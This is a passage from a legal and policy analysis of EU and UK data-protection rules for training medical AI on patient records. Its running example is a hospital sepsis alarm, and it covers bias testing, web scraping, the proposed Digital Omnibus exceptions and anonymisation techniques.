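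Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) point out in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* that the regulation prescribes no method for verifying that an export is anonymous. They consider verification straightforward for program code or totals from a large register, but potentially impossible for a complex mix of data. Checking every export by hand would require experts in every field of health research. They would rather train researchers, give them automated feedback, and store all exports so that the access body can examine them later if a concern arises.

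That is a sensible way to handle tables for a journal article. It is riskier for a model, because by the time someone finds that the model reveals patients' data, a company may already have installed it in fifty hospitals, and the data will have left the secure environment.

Some British research environments already test models before release. HIC, the health informatics centre at the University of Dundee, uses software to "interrogate" and "attack" a model and measure how much it reveals, as described in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. It also assesses models that researchers want to bring in if those models were trained on sensitive data. HIC counts moving a model between two projects as both an export and an import, according to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*.

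Under similar rules, the sepsis company would need one check when it brought the current alarm back into the environment for retraining and another when it exported the new version. Article 73 sets no deadline for reviewing a download, so quarterly updates could be delayed. The company could retrain inside the environment every quarter but export a new version only when it is clearly better than the old one, which would also reduce the number of exported models that might leak personal data.

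### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight is a British model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It became the subject of a dispute even though researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment. The training data covered about 57 million people, and NHS England had removed direct identifiers such as names. According to DESIblitz, the latest version used Meta's Llama 2 language model and 10 billion health events from 2018 to 2023.

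Some of the data came from family doctors (GPs), who had supplied them for research on COVID-19. In May 2025 a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England questioning whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that the committee had not known the GP data were being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. In a statement of 4 June, the RCGP (2025) stressed that GPs are controllers of their patients' data and want to be sure that nobody uses the data beyond the agreed scope.

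NHS England paused the project in early June. According to ICT&health, the researchers argued that data rules issued during the pandemic covered the project because they were using Foresight only for research related to COVID-19. The committee also objected that nobody had taken the project to a doctors' advisory group before using the data.

Descriptions of the project make the researchers' defence harder to accept. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", which could cover almost any illness since 2020. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes a general tool for finding chances to intervene early. A study of how COVID-19 affects later heart disease would fit the original purpose, but a model that predicts everyone's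 future health is much broader, even if its first users use it only to study COVID-19.

Although names were removed, experts still warned that detailed health records can identify people (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*).

In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained separately to the ICO, arguing that NHS England could not show it had followed its own approval process. The public register of data uses had one line from 2020, which did not describe Foresight, a project that began in 2023. In September the ICO released part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model and withheld the rest (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling on Foresight since then, and NHS England's undated case study still lists the project as "currently paused".

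The EHDS would make this failure less likely. An access body must publish each application soon after it arrives and each permit within 30 working days, including the purpose. Family doctors could then have read about a plan to train a general model before the training began. They would still have no veto, and a broadly worded permit could cause the same argument about what its purpose covered.

### Clinical-trial data and the proposed Biotech Act

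National authorities in the EU have disagreed about which legal basis covers the use of patients' data in clinical trials, so a company running the same trial in several countries may have to justify that use differently in each one. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's proposed European Biotech Act would amend Article 93 of the Clinical Trials Regulation to create a single basis for the whole EU. This basis would cover both sponsors (the organisations responsible for trials) and investigators (the doctors who conduct them).

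The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 10 March 2026. In its press release, the EDPS (2026) welcomes the single basis as a significant improvement in legal clarity. But MediaLaws' *Biotech Act* reports that the two bodies warn that simpler rules must not reduce the protection of health and genetic data. Digital Watch's *Data watchdogs seek safeguards in biotech law* reports that they also want the law to define more clearly who is a controller and to limit the proposed 25-year retention of data.

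Their concern about retention matters for model training because a company that holds trial data for 25 years will be tempted to train on them long after the trial. Keeping records so that inspectors can verify a result is a different purpose from developing a model, so a clear legal basis for running the trial would not automatically cover the training.

The proposal is unlikely to help the sepsis group much. The Clinical Trials Regulation governs trials of medicines, but software that warns of sepsis is a medical device, and studies of devices come under other rules. The new basis would be more useful to a drug company whose trial protocol for a sepsis treatment includes training a model to predict which participants will respond to it.

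## Bias testing, published data and sensitive data collected by accident

Developers who can rely on neither patients' consent nor a suitable research or health law sometimes turn to narrower rules. The EU's AI Act lets them use sensitive data to test a system for bias. The GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data when people have published the data themselves, and a pending amendment would allow sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident. None of these rules lets the hospital group train its sepsis alarm on patients' records, but the bias rule can help it check whether the alarm works equally well for all patients.

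### The AI Act's rule on bias testing

Engineers need to know patients' ethnic origin to test whether a model works poorly for an ethnic minority, and ethnic origin is special-category data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, let providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally" use special-category data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Organisations that use the system are its deployers. A sepsis alarm will usually be high-risk because it is medical software that an independent body must assess before anyone sells it.

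The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the Digital Omnibus that is still under negotiation, moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as Digital Policy Alert records, extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The extension to deployers helps hospitals. If the software company sells the alarm under its own name, the company is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. Only the group knows its patients' ethnic origin, but under the old wording it could not have relied on the permission to run its own test.

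The EDPB and the EDPS examined the extension in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, which Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* summarises. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the two bodies feared that a narrow exception could come to cover a very broad range of systems. The Commission had also proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Council moved to restore the strict test, and the final agreement kept it.

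Anyone who uses the permission must meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The controller pseudonymises the data, secures them with state-of-the-art methods and sets technical limits on their reuse.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the controller documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
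- The controller deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The controller's records explain why the use was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Recital 70 of the AI Act links the permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest. The AI Act therefore supplies the law that this exception requires, but the controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

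### Checking the sepsis alarm for ethnic bias

Suppose doctors notice that the alarm seems to miss more cases among the minority in the earlier worked example, who make up a tenth of the patients. Nobody can check this, because engineers left ethnic origin out of the data. The 40,000 validation records include 1,760 sepsis cases, 320 of them from the minority.

The group must first show that other data would not be enough. Synthetic records reproduce patterns from real ones, and the real records here do not include ethnic origin. Country of birth and interpreter language are imprecise substitutes that can themselves fall under Article 9. National sepsis statistics cannot show which patients this alarm missed.

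The group then has to limit how much ethnic origin data it uses. To measure the share of sepsis cases the alarm catches, it needs the ethnic origin of only the 1,760 patients who had sepsis. To compare false alarms, it can take a random sample of 4,000 patients who did not have sepsis. About 385 of them would belong to the minority, and if the alarm wrongly went off for 10% of these, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The whole test needs the ethnic origin of 5,760 people, fewer than 3% of the group's 200,000 patients. Adding ethnic origin to every record would be hard to justify as strictly necessary.

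A small hospital team adds the information to a coded copy of those records, in a workspace that logs access and blocks exports. The software company sees only the totals. The AI Act does not specify whether a processor is one of the "other parties" that must not have access, so keeping the company out of the workspace is the safest choice.

| | Sepsis cases | Caught before the fix | Caught after the fix |
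|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 320 | 237 (74.1%) | 251 (78.4%) |
| Everyone else | 1,440 | 1,152 (80.0%) | 1,154 (80.1%) |

The first gap, 5.9 points, is slightly larger than its margin of error of 5.2. Engineers trace it to fingertip oxygen sensors, which can read too high on darker skin. They replace the sensor readings with oxygen levels from blood tests and retrain the model. The gap falls to 1.7 points, but the margin of error is about 5 points, so the test cannot rule out a remaining gap of six points.

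This uncertainty complicates the duty to delete, which begins once the group has corrected the bias. The group should therefore define "corrected" before it starts, for example as a gap below two points in two successive quarterly versions, and set a final date for deletion. It then deletes the test copy and keeps the totals. If a later version shows new signs of bias, the group can run another test with a fresh justification.

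If the group relied on consent to train the alarm, it might also want to test the alarm on patients who had not consented, since their absence from the training data could have caused the bias. The permission covers all special-category data, including health records, so the group has a serious argument for testing on data from patients who never answered the request, but a much weaker one for those who ticked "no" on a form that asked about training and testing.

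### Why the bias rule does not cover ordinary training

Correcting a bias can involve some training. If nothing less intrusive worked, engineers could use ethnic origin to give the minority's records more weight in one corrective round of training. They could not make ethnic origin a permanent input to the model, because the alarm would then need it for every new patient, long after the group had to delete the test data.

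A company might even argue that its model is biased because it learned from too few minority patients, and that it may therefore use 50,000 more of their health records without consent. It may well be right about the cause of the bias. But more data nearly always help some group of patients, so by this reasoning almost any training could count as bias correction. To show strict necessity, the company would have to identify a particular bias and explain why reweighting or recruiting volunteers would not correct it. Even then, it would have to delete the records once the bias was corrected, so it could not use them in the next quarterly round.

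### Data that people have published themselves

Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR lifts the ban on processing special category data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public, so it is not enough that anyone can find the data online. Visiting a website about a disease does not meet this test, and clicking "like" or "share" meets it only if the person had already chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to show such activity to an unlimited number of people.

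The Court limited the exception further in *Schrems v Meta* (Case C-446/21), decided in October 2024. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. The Court accepted that he might have made this fact manifestly public, but left that question to the Austrian courts. It held that his statement did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from outside apps and websites, to personalise the ads it showed him.

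A developer therefore needs to check who published each item, for what audience, and exactly what they disclosed. The answers below apply the two judgments to examples the Court has not decided.

| Data found online | Does Article 9(2)(e) cover their use? |
|---|---|
| A woman's public blog about her own diabetes | Probably, for what she wrote about her diabetes |
| Her post in a support group that only members can read | No, because she chose a limited audience |
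| A father's public post about his adult son's leukaemia | No, because the son did not publish it |
| Hospital records that hackers leaked | No, because the patients did not publish them |
| A genome that a man uploaded to an open database | Probably for him, but not for what it reveals about his relatives |
| A face template that software made from a public selfie | Doubtful, because the person published a picture and not the template |

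Predictions are a further problem because they can create new health data that nobody has made public. For example, a company might train a model to detect depression from public posts about sleep, work and music. The users published the posts, but they never said publicly that they were depressed.

If the blogger deletes her posts in 2028, the company may still have a copy from 2026 when it retrains its model. She did make the data public, and the GDPR does not expressly end the exception when someone takes a post down, but it is difficult to describe data as manifestly public after their author has visibly withdrawn them. A careful company would check before each round of training whether its sources are still online and drop those that are not.

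The exception is of almost no use for the sepsis alarm, because patients do not post their hourly blood pressure and laboratory results.

### The EDPB's draft on web scraping

Web scraping means using automated tools to extract and store information from websites. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, train their models on huge amounts of scraped material. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July, cover private organisations that scrape for this purpose, hire someone else to do it or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. They do not cover an organisation's use of its own data, such as a hospital training a model on its own charts. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

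The draft recommends that developers define precisely what data to collect, consider using synthetic data, and exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data or that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, developers can filter the material again and anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. Under this approach, the developer of a general chatbot should block patient forums before collection rather than search for diagnoses afterwards.

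Some sensitive data will get through anyway, which Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* calls practically unavoidable when scraping at scale. To address this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about people who wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. Because a search engine cannot examine every page in advance, the CJEU applied the ban on processing sensitive data to it only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the ban applied when someone asked the search engine to remove a link.

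The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent both their collection and dissemination. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* interprets this as requiring demonstrable safeguards before, during and after training. The developer must also assess whether the reasoning applies to its case.

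Under the same draft, however, scraping special-category data requires an Article 9(2) exception, and Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* stresses that this applies even to incidental processing. *GC and Others* is not one of those exceptions. The comparison with search engines is also imperfect, since a search engine points to pages that others publish, while a developer copies them and builds a product from the copies. Developers can reasonably argue that the judgment covers them, but their right to rely on it is not settled.

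### The proposed exception for accidental data

The Commission wants to close this gap with a new exception. CED (2026), a paper from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the proposed Article 9(2)(k), which covers processing "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or model. Under a new Article 9(5), the developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any that it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

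In its draft of 22 June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, made explicit that the proposed exception is "limited to incidental and residual processing of special categories of data". The exception would not generally permit training on health records, because the developer must not have intended to process the data, must have tried to filter them out, and must not need them.

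The Council's agreed position of 21 October keeps this limit. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, training data may contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A company must not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Council's version. The finer details come from the Council's spring and summer 2026 drafts, as set out in the June text, on ztfr.eu and in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

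| | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI development and operation, with the limit to unneeded data in a recital | Only incidental and residual data |
| When data may stay | Removal would take disproportionate effort | Removal is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort |
| Protection of data that stay | No use in outputs and no disclosure to third parties | The same, and no further use for other purposes |
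| Proof | Effective safeguards throughout the system's life | Regular checks that the safeguards work, with documentation |
| Data that users enter into a running system | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |

Under the June draft, a developer might leave data in place if, for example, removing it would require "re-engineering the AI system or AI model". That may apply to a large language model that has memorised somebody's diagnosis, but it would rarely excuse a developer whose small model takes minutes to retrain. A developer that retrains every quarter anyway would also struggle to explain why it could not remove the data before the next round.

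### Why a health dataset falls outside it

In the Council's June draft, the exception for incidental data does not cover cases where sensitive data are "necessary for the purpose of the processing". The draft refers developers who need such data to the existing exceptions or to the AI Act's rule on bias. The sepsis group chose its patients' blood results, diagnoses and temperatures because it could not train the alarm without them, so filtering them out would leave no usable dataset. The draft also gives voice and images as examples of data whose use can go beyond the incidental, so a company could not use the exception to build a face-recognition model from scraped portraits.

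The exception might still cover a little of the group's data. A nurse's note could mention that a patient asked for a priest or was worried about missing a union meeting. Religion and union membership play no part in predicting sepsis, so these remarks could count as residue if the group had tried to filter them out. The health data in the same note would still need another exception. This assumes that the final law lets a controller assess each kind of data separately, which the draft does not expressly say.

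The Digital Omnibus also contains an exception for biometric verification, which checks whether someone is who they say they are. This exception would not help a company train a model either. Under the June draft, the person must have sole control of the biometric data or of the key that unlocks them, so a company could not collect thousands of templates to improve its software.

### Arguments over the AI provisions

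Supporters of the exception point out that nobody can guarantee that billions of scraped pages contain no health data. According to ztfr.eu, a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful. The Council's June draft is likewise meant to avoid hindering AI disproportionately.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, replies that the GDPR's current provisions are sufficient and AI needs no such privilege. The EDPB's scraping draft gives this argument some support, because it allows for some incidental sensitive data without a new exception. But it does so through a case-by-case analogy with search engines. A written exception with fixed duties would be easier for developers to follow and for authorities to enforce.

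The EU's data protection bodies addressed the proposal in Joint Opinion 2/2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (17 April 2026) presents the limit to incidental and residual processing as consistent with that opinion. The bodies therefore disagreed with the Commission more about how broad the exception should be than about whether to have one.

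In March, EDRi commented on an earlier Council draft. It acknowledged that the draft's sequence of avoiding, removing and protecting sensitive data was stricter than the Commission's version, but objected that such data could still remain inside AI systems. It then recommended keeping the Commission's text as the more protective one, which is hard to reconcile with its own analysis. Its underlying concern is still sound, because a developer has little incentive to look hard for data that it must delete once found. The exception will therefore protect people only if authorities check how well developers search.

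Noyb mainly criticizes a different provision, the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which states that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. The April note dropped it, partly because data protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could do so. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a September draft restored it. The October position includes it as Article 88bis.

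In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the result "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies could use almost any personal data for AI without asking, including data people entered decades ago, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen is less critical of the article and points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights.

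noyb's warning goes too far for hospital records, because legitimate interest does not lift the ban in Article 9 and the new article would not change that. The danger is greater with scraped data. A company could meet both requirements without anyone's consent by using legitimate interest as its legal basis and the new exception for any health data it collected by accident. The outcome would depend on how strictly authorities interpreted "incidental". If a company scrapes a million posts from a site where people discuss their illnesses, the health data it collects are not incidental, whatever it says it intended.

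### Where the proposal stands

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections concerned matters such as cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote does not show that it opposes the AI provisions. Noyb counts Germany among the supporters of those provisions.

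Parliament is further behind. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in early October, and Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position only in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, a developer who discovers health data in a scraped training set can rely only on the existing exceptions and the EDPB's draft.

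## Anonymising the training data

A developer who finds no suitable Article 9 exception may try to avoid needing one by training on anonymous data. The GDPR does not apply to data if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify a person from it. The developer then needs neither a legal basis nor an exception, and can retrain as often as it likes. But hospital records detailed enough to predict sepsis often contain enough information to identify the patient.

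### The legal test and EDPS v SRB

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The risk of identification does not have to be zero. Under the CJEU's case law, a means of identification does not count if its likelihood of success is insignificant in reality because it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or be illegal.

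Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, with or without a name, which makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (adopted 7 July 2026) give the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. Similarly, a hospital's records may show thousands of people with pneumonia, but perhaps only one 71-year-old with a transplanted kidney who arrived with it on the night of 3 March.

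Hospitals often share pseudonymised records and keep the key to the codes. The EU authorities took a strict view of this in their 2014 opinion on anonymisation. They considered what the controller "or any other person" could do to identify people and, as Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* recounts, expected controllers to destroy the raw identifiers. A dispute about a failing Spanish bank led to a more flexible approach.

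In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, intervened at Banco Popular Español. It later passed comments from affected shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes to which only the SRB held the key. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the SRB had not mentioned Deloitte in its privacy statement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found a breach, the EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

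In *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 4 September 2025), the CJEU held that coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. But it also held that a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the controller collects the data. The SRB could identify the shareholders at that point, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them from the codes.

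### The EDPB's assessment, step by step

The draft guidelines build on this judgment. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. Under the draft, a controller would proceed roughly like this:

1. Decide for whom the data should be anonymous. This may be one company, or everyone if the data will go online.
2. Ask whether the data relate to people through their content, purpose or effect. Patient records always do.
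3. List the data, along with any other information that people with access to them hold or could obtain. If names or other obvious identifiers remain, the data are personal and the assessment ends.
4. Choose an approach. The simplified approach asks whether anyone at all could identify a person. The contextual approach examines what each relevant organisation could do. A controller can start with the simplified one and switch if the data fail.
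5. Test the data against the three criteria in the table below.
6. If the data fail a criterion, check whether the failure really lets someone identify a person.
7. Document the result and repeat the assessment from time to time.

| Criterion | The data pass if | How sepsis records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | One patient has a unique series of hourly temperatures. |
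| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | A patient's age and admission date match a news report about a car crash. |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Every 71-year-old from one village had sepsis. |

Data can fail a criterion and still be anonymous. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique but nothing connects any of them to an identifiable person.

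No Inference needs the most care, because any useful medical dataset supports conclusions about patients. A conclusion counts against anonymity only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the data rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB suggests a way to check the last condition. Let D be the original records, D′ the same records without one patient, and A the anonymisation process. If A(D′) supports the same conclusion about that patient as A(D), it did not come from her data. For example, the conclusion that falling blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis passes this check, even though a doctor can apply it to her.

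### When coded records are anonymous for the software company

Suppose the software company wants to train its next product to sell to other hospitals. The hospital group removes names, nurses' notes and exact dates, and sends the company coded blood results and vital signs. The group keeps the key, so the records remain personal data for the group. The company has no key and no access to the group's systems, and decides for itself how to use the records. This resembles the EDPB's example of a hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own ability to identify the patients.

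The company has a good argument for some of the data. The EDPB thinks that records of patients' physiological states can pass the No Linkage test if the hospital collects similar values from many patients and the state tends to vary over time. Few people outside the hospital would know a patient's potassium level at 4 a.m. on her second day. Ages, unusual diagnoses and admission dates are riskier, because neighbours may know them or newspapers may have reported them.

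The argument fails if the company works on the group's instructions, as it does for the group's own alarm. The EDPB judges a processor by what its controller can do, so the company is handling personal data even if it could never identify a patient itself. However, the EDPB (2026) reports that some participants in a stakeholder meeting thought well-pseudonymised data could be anonymous for a processor. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* finds the EDPB's position striking because the SRB case itself concerned a processor, although the Court could not take that into account.

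An independent company can also lose the benefit of the judgment if it is reasonably likely to send the records to someone who may be able to identify the patients, because the records then become personal data for the company too. This could easily happen during retraining, for example if an engineer notices an impossible potassium value and sends the record back to be checked by the hospital, which holds the key to the patients' identities. In the EDPB's example, the records never return to the hospital.

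The EDPB does not treat a contract that forbids the company to identify patients as a legal prohibition, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. It also warns against assuming that a company has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. Even a legal prohibition may not help if criminals are likely to ignore it. If hackers could steal both the company's records and the group's key, the records would not be anonymous for the hackers, so the group's security matters too.

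Whether records are anonymous can also change over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, the records become personal data again, and the company needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception before it trains the next version of the model.

The EDPB may have been more flexible in its May 2026 letter advising the Commission on the search data that Google must share with rivals. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB called some of the data "highly unique" but accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. The lawyer Peter Craddock argues that this standard is looser than the one in the July draft. But the EDPB warned that the measures might not be sufficient elsewhere, so a company with hospital records could not safely rely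 on the letter.

### The proposed clause on pseudonymised data

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed writing a version of the SRB judgment into the definition of personal data. Under the proposed text, quoted in the National Law Review, information would not become personal for an organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify someone. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that this contradicted the judgment. The proposal would have let a company pass coded records to a hospital that held the key and still treat them as anonymous in its own hands.

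The Council's agreed position keeps the existing definition, as White reports, and adds a separate Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. If that third party passed the data to someone who could identify them, this would again count as processing personal data. Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

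This clause would give the software company more certainty but little extra freedom, because it largely matches the EDPB's draft. Like the rest of the Digital Omnibus, it is not yet law.

### A ground for the anonymisation itself

Anonymising patients' records is itself a use of special-category data, so the controller needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for it. The EDPB presumes that the ground for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. That would help researchers who anonymise a study's data as part of the study, but not a hospital that collected records for care and now wants to anonymise them so that a company can build a product.

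Controllers who turn to anonymisation because they have no exception for training therefore still need an exception for the anonymisation itself, though not for years of retraining. The group could ask patients to consent to the anonymisation with a separate question on the sepsis form, such as "Do you consent to Example Hospitals making an anonymous copy of your record for Example Software to use in its own products?"

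If the records are anonymous only for the company, they are still personal data for the group. The group therefore needs a legal basis and an exception for disclosing them, and must tell patients that the company will receive them. It would also have to reword the question. The EDPB warns controllers not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable, so "coded copy" would be more accurate.

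### Removing identifiers and grouping records

Even after names, addresses and patient numbers are removed, the remaining details can still identify people in combination. PPC Land describes an EDPB example in which a table lists five patients by sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease. Each combination is unique, so the table fails the No Record Isolation test.

In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This statistical estimate assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes. Few hospital datasets contain that many demographic details, but an attacker can also use diagnoses and dates to re-identify patients.

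Engineers can make records less distinctive by grouping values, for example by replacing a date of birth with a five-year range. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its potentially identifying values with at least k − 1 others. The following invented records all belong to women. The hospital releases only the last three columns, which makes the records 5-anonymous:

| Date of birth | Postcode | Birth years released | Area released | Diagnosis |
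|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 1950 | 4021 | 1950–1954 | 40xx | Lupus |
| 19 January 1951 | 4037 | 1950–1954 | 40xx | Lupus |
| 8 August 1952 | 4012 | 1950–1954 | 40xx | Lupus |
| 27 November 1953 | 4058 | 1950–1954 | 40xx | Lupus |
| 14 June 1954 | 4033 | 1950–1954 | 40xx | Lupus |

A neighbour who knows that Maria was born in 1952, lives in this area and is in the dataset cannot tell which record is hers, but learns that she has lupus because all five women in the group have it. A stricter rule called l-diversity requires at least l different diagnoses in each group. If one of the five women had asthma instead, the group would satisfy the rule for l = 2, but the neighbour could still be 80% sure that Maria has lupus.

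The neighbour needs to know that Maria's record is in the data. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute can discount this danger because nobody likely to obtain its table would know which patients it covers. The hospital group would find this harder to argue if it released all its patients' records, because anyone who knew Maria had been treated there would know she was included. Releasing a random sample would leave some doubt about whether she was.

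Grouping also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If engineers divide each of eight features into four ranges, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and the 200,000 patients could fill at most 40,000 of them with five patients each. With ten features there are more than a million combinations, and many patients would be alone in theirs. Engineers can instead group only the values an outsider might know, such as age and postcode, and leave the blood results exact, but they then have to justify that choice for every column.

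*k-Anonymity in practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021) found that models generally became less accurate as the required k increased, but that the loss depended heavily on the dataset and the grouping method. For sepsis, wide ranges could hide important changes. A temperature rise from 37.1 to 38.9 degrees would not show up in a dataset that grouped all temperatures from 37 to 39 together.

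### Synthetic records

Engineers can train a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial patient records, called synthetic data, instead of altering the real ones. Training the generator uses the real records, so it needs the same legal grounds as any other anonymisation. Synthetic data is not automatically anonymous. The EDPB points out that it can still support conclusions about real people, for instance if the generator has nearly copied an unusual record.

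In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested privacy attacks on synthetic datasets. They found that the datasets either failed to protect some people against inference or lost much of their usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which patterns a generator would preserve. Engineers can build in differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record, but this usually reduces accuracy.

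*Reliability of Supervised Machine Learning Using Synthetic Data in Health Care* (Rankin, Black and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on real and synthetic versions of 19 health datasets, testing them all on real data. It found that 92% of the models trained on synthetic data were less accurate than their counterparts trained on real data. Tree-based models lost about 18 to 19 percentage points of accuracy on average, and other kinds lost about 6 to 7. Newer synthetic data generators may do better, but a hospital should test this on its own data before it stops training on real records.

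A generator whose training data includes only 800 sepsis cases from the minority in the earlier worked example may blur them into the general pattern or reproduce a few too closely. Synthetic records are safer for writing and testing code, where it matters little if the artificial patients are not quite realistic. The final training run can then use real records under a valid exception.

### Genomes, images and rare diseases

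A whole genome is very hard to anonymise because it is unique to a person (apart from identical twins), never changes, and overlaps with the genomes of relatives. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou (2026) considers a hospital that removes names and birthdates from genome sequences and sends them to a research institute for a rare-disease project. The institute has no key and no access to the hospital's records, but a patient may still be identifiable through a relative's genetic information that neither organisation holds. Chatzitheodorou notes that the EDPB's draft does not yet address this case.

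Someone can identify the patient behind an unnamed genome by uploading it to a genealogy website, finding a distant cousin who has shared their DNA there, building the family tree and narrowing it down by age, sex and region. This can work even if the patient has never taken a DNA test, and they can't prevent a cousin from taking one. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) examined a database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

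The institute could reply that it would never do this and that the website's terms forbid it. Under the EDPB's draft, motives and contracts carry little weight, so neither answer is enough by itself. It is therefore safer to treat whole genomes as personal data for anyone who holds them. If the sepsis alarm needs only one genetic marker that a fifth of the population carries, the group can share whether each person has that marker and withhold the sequence.

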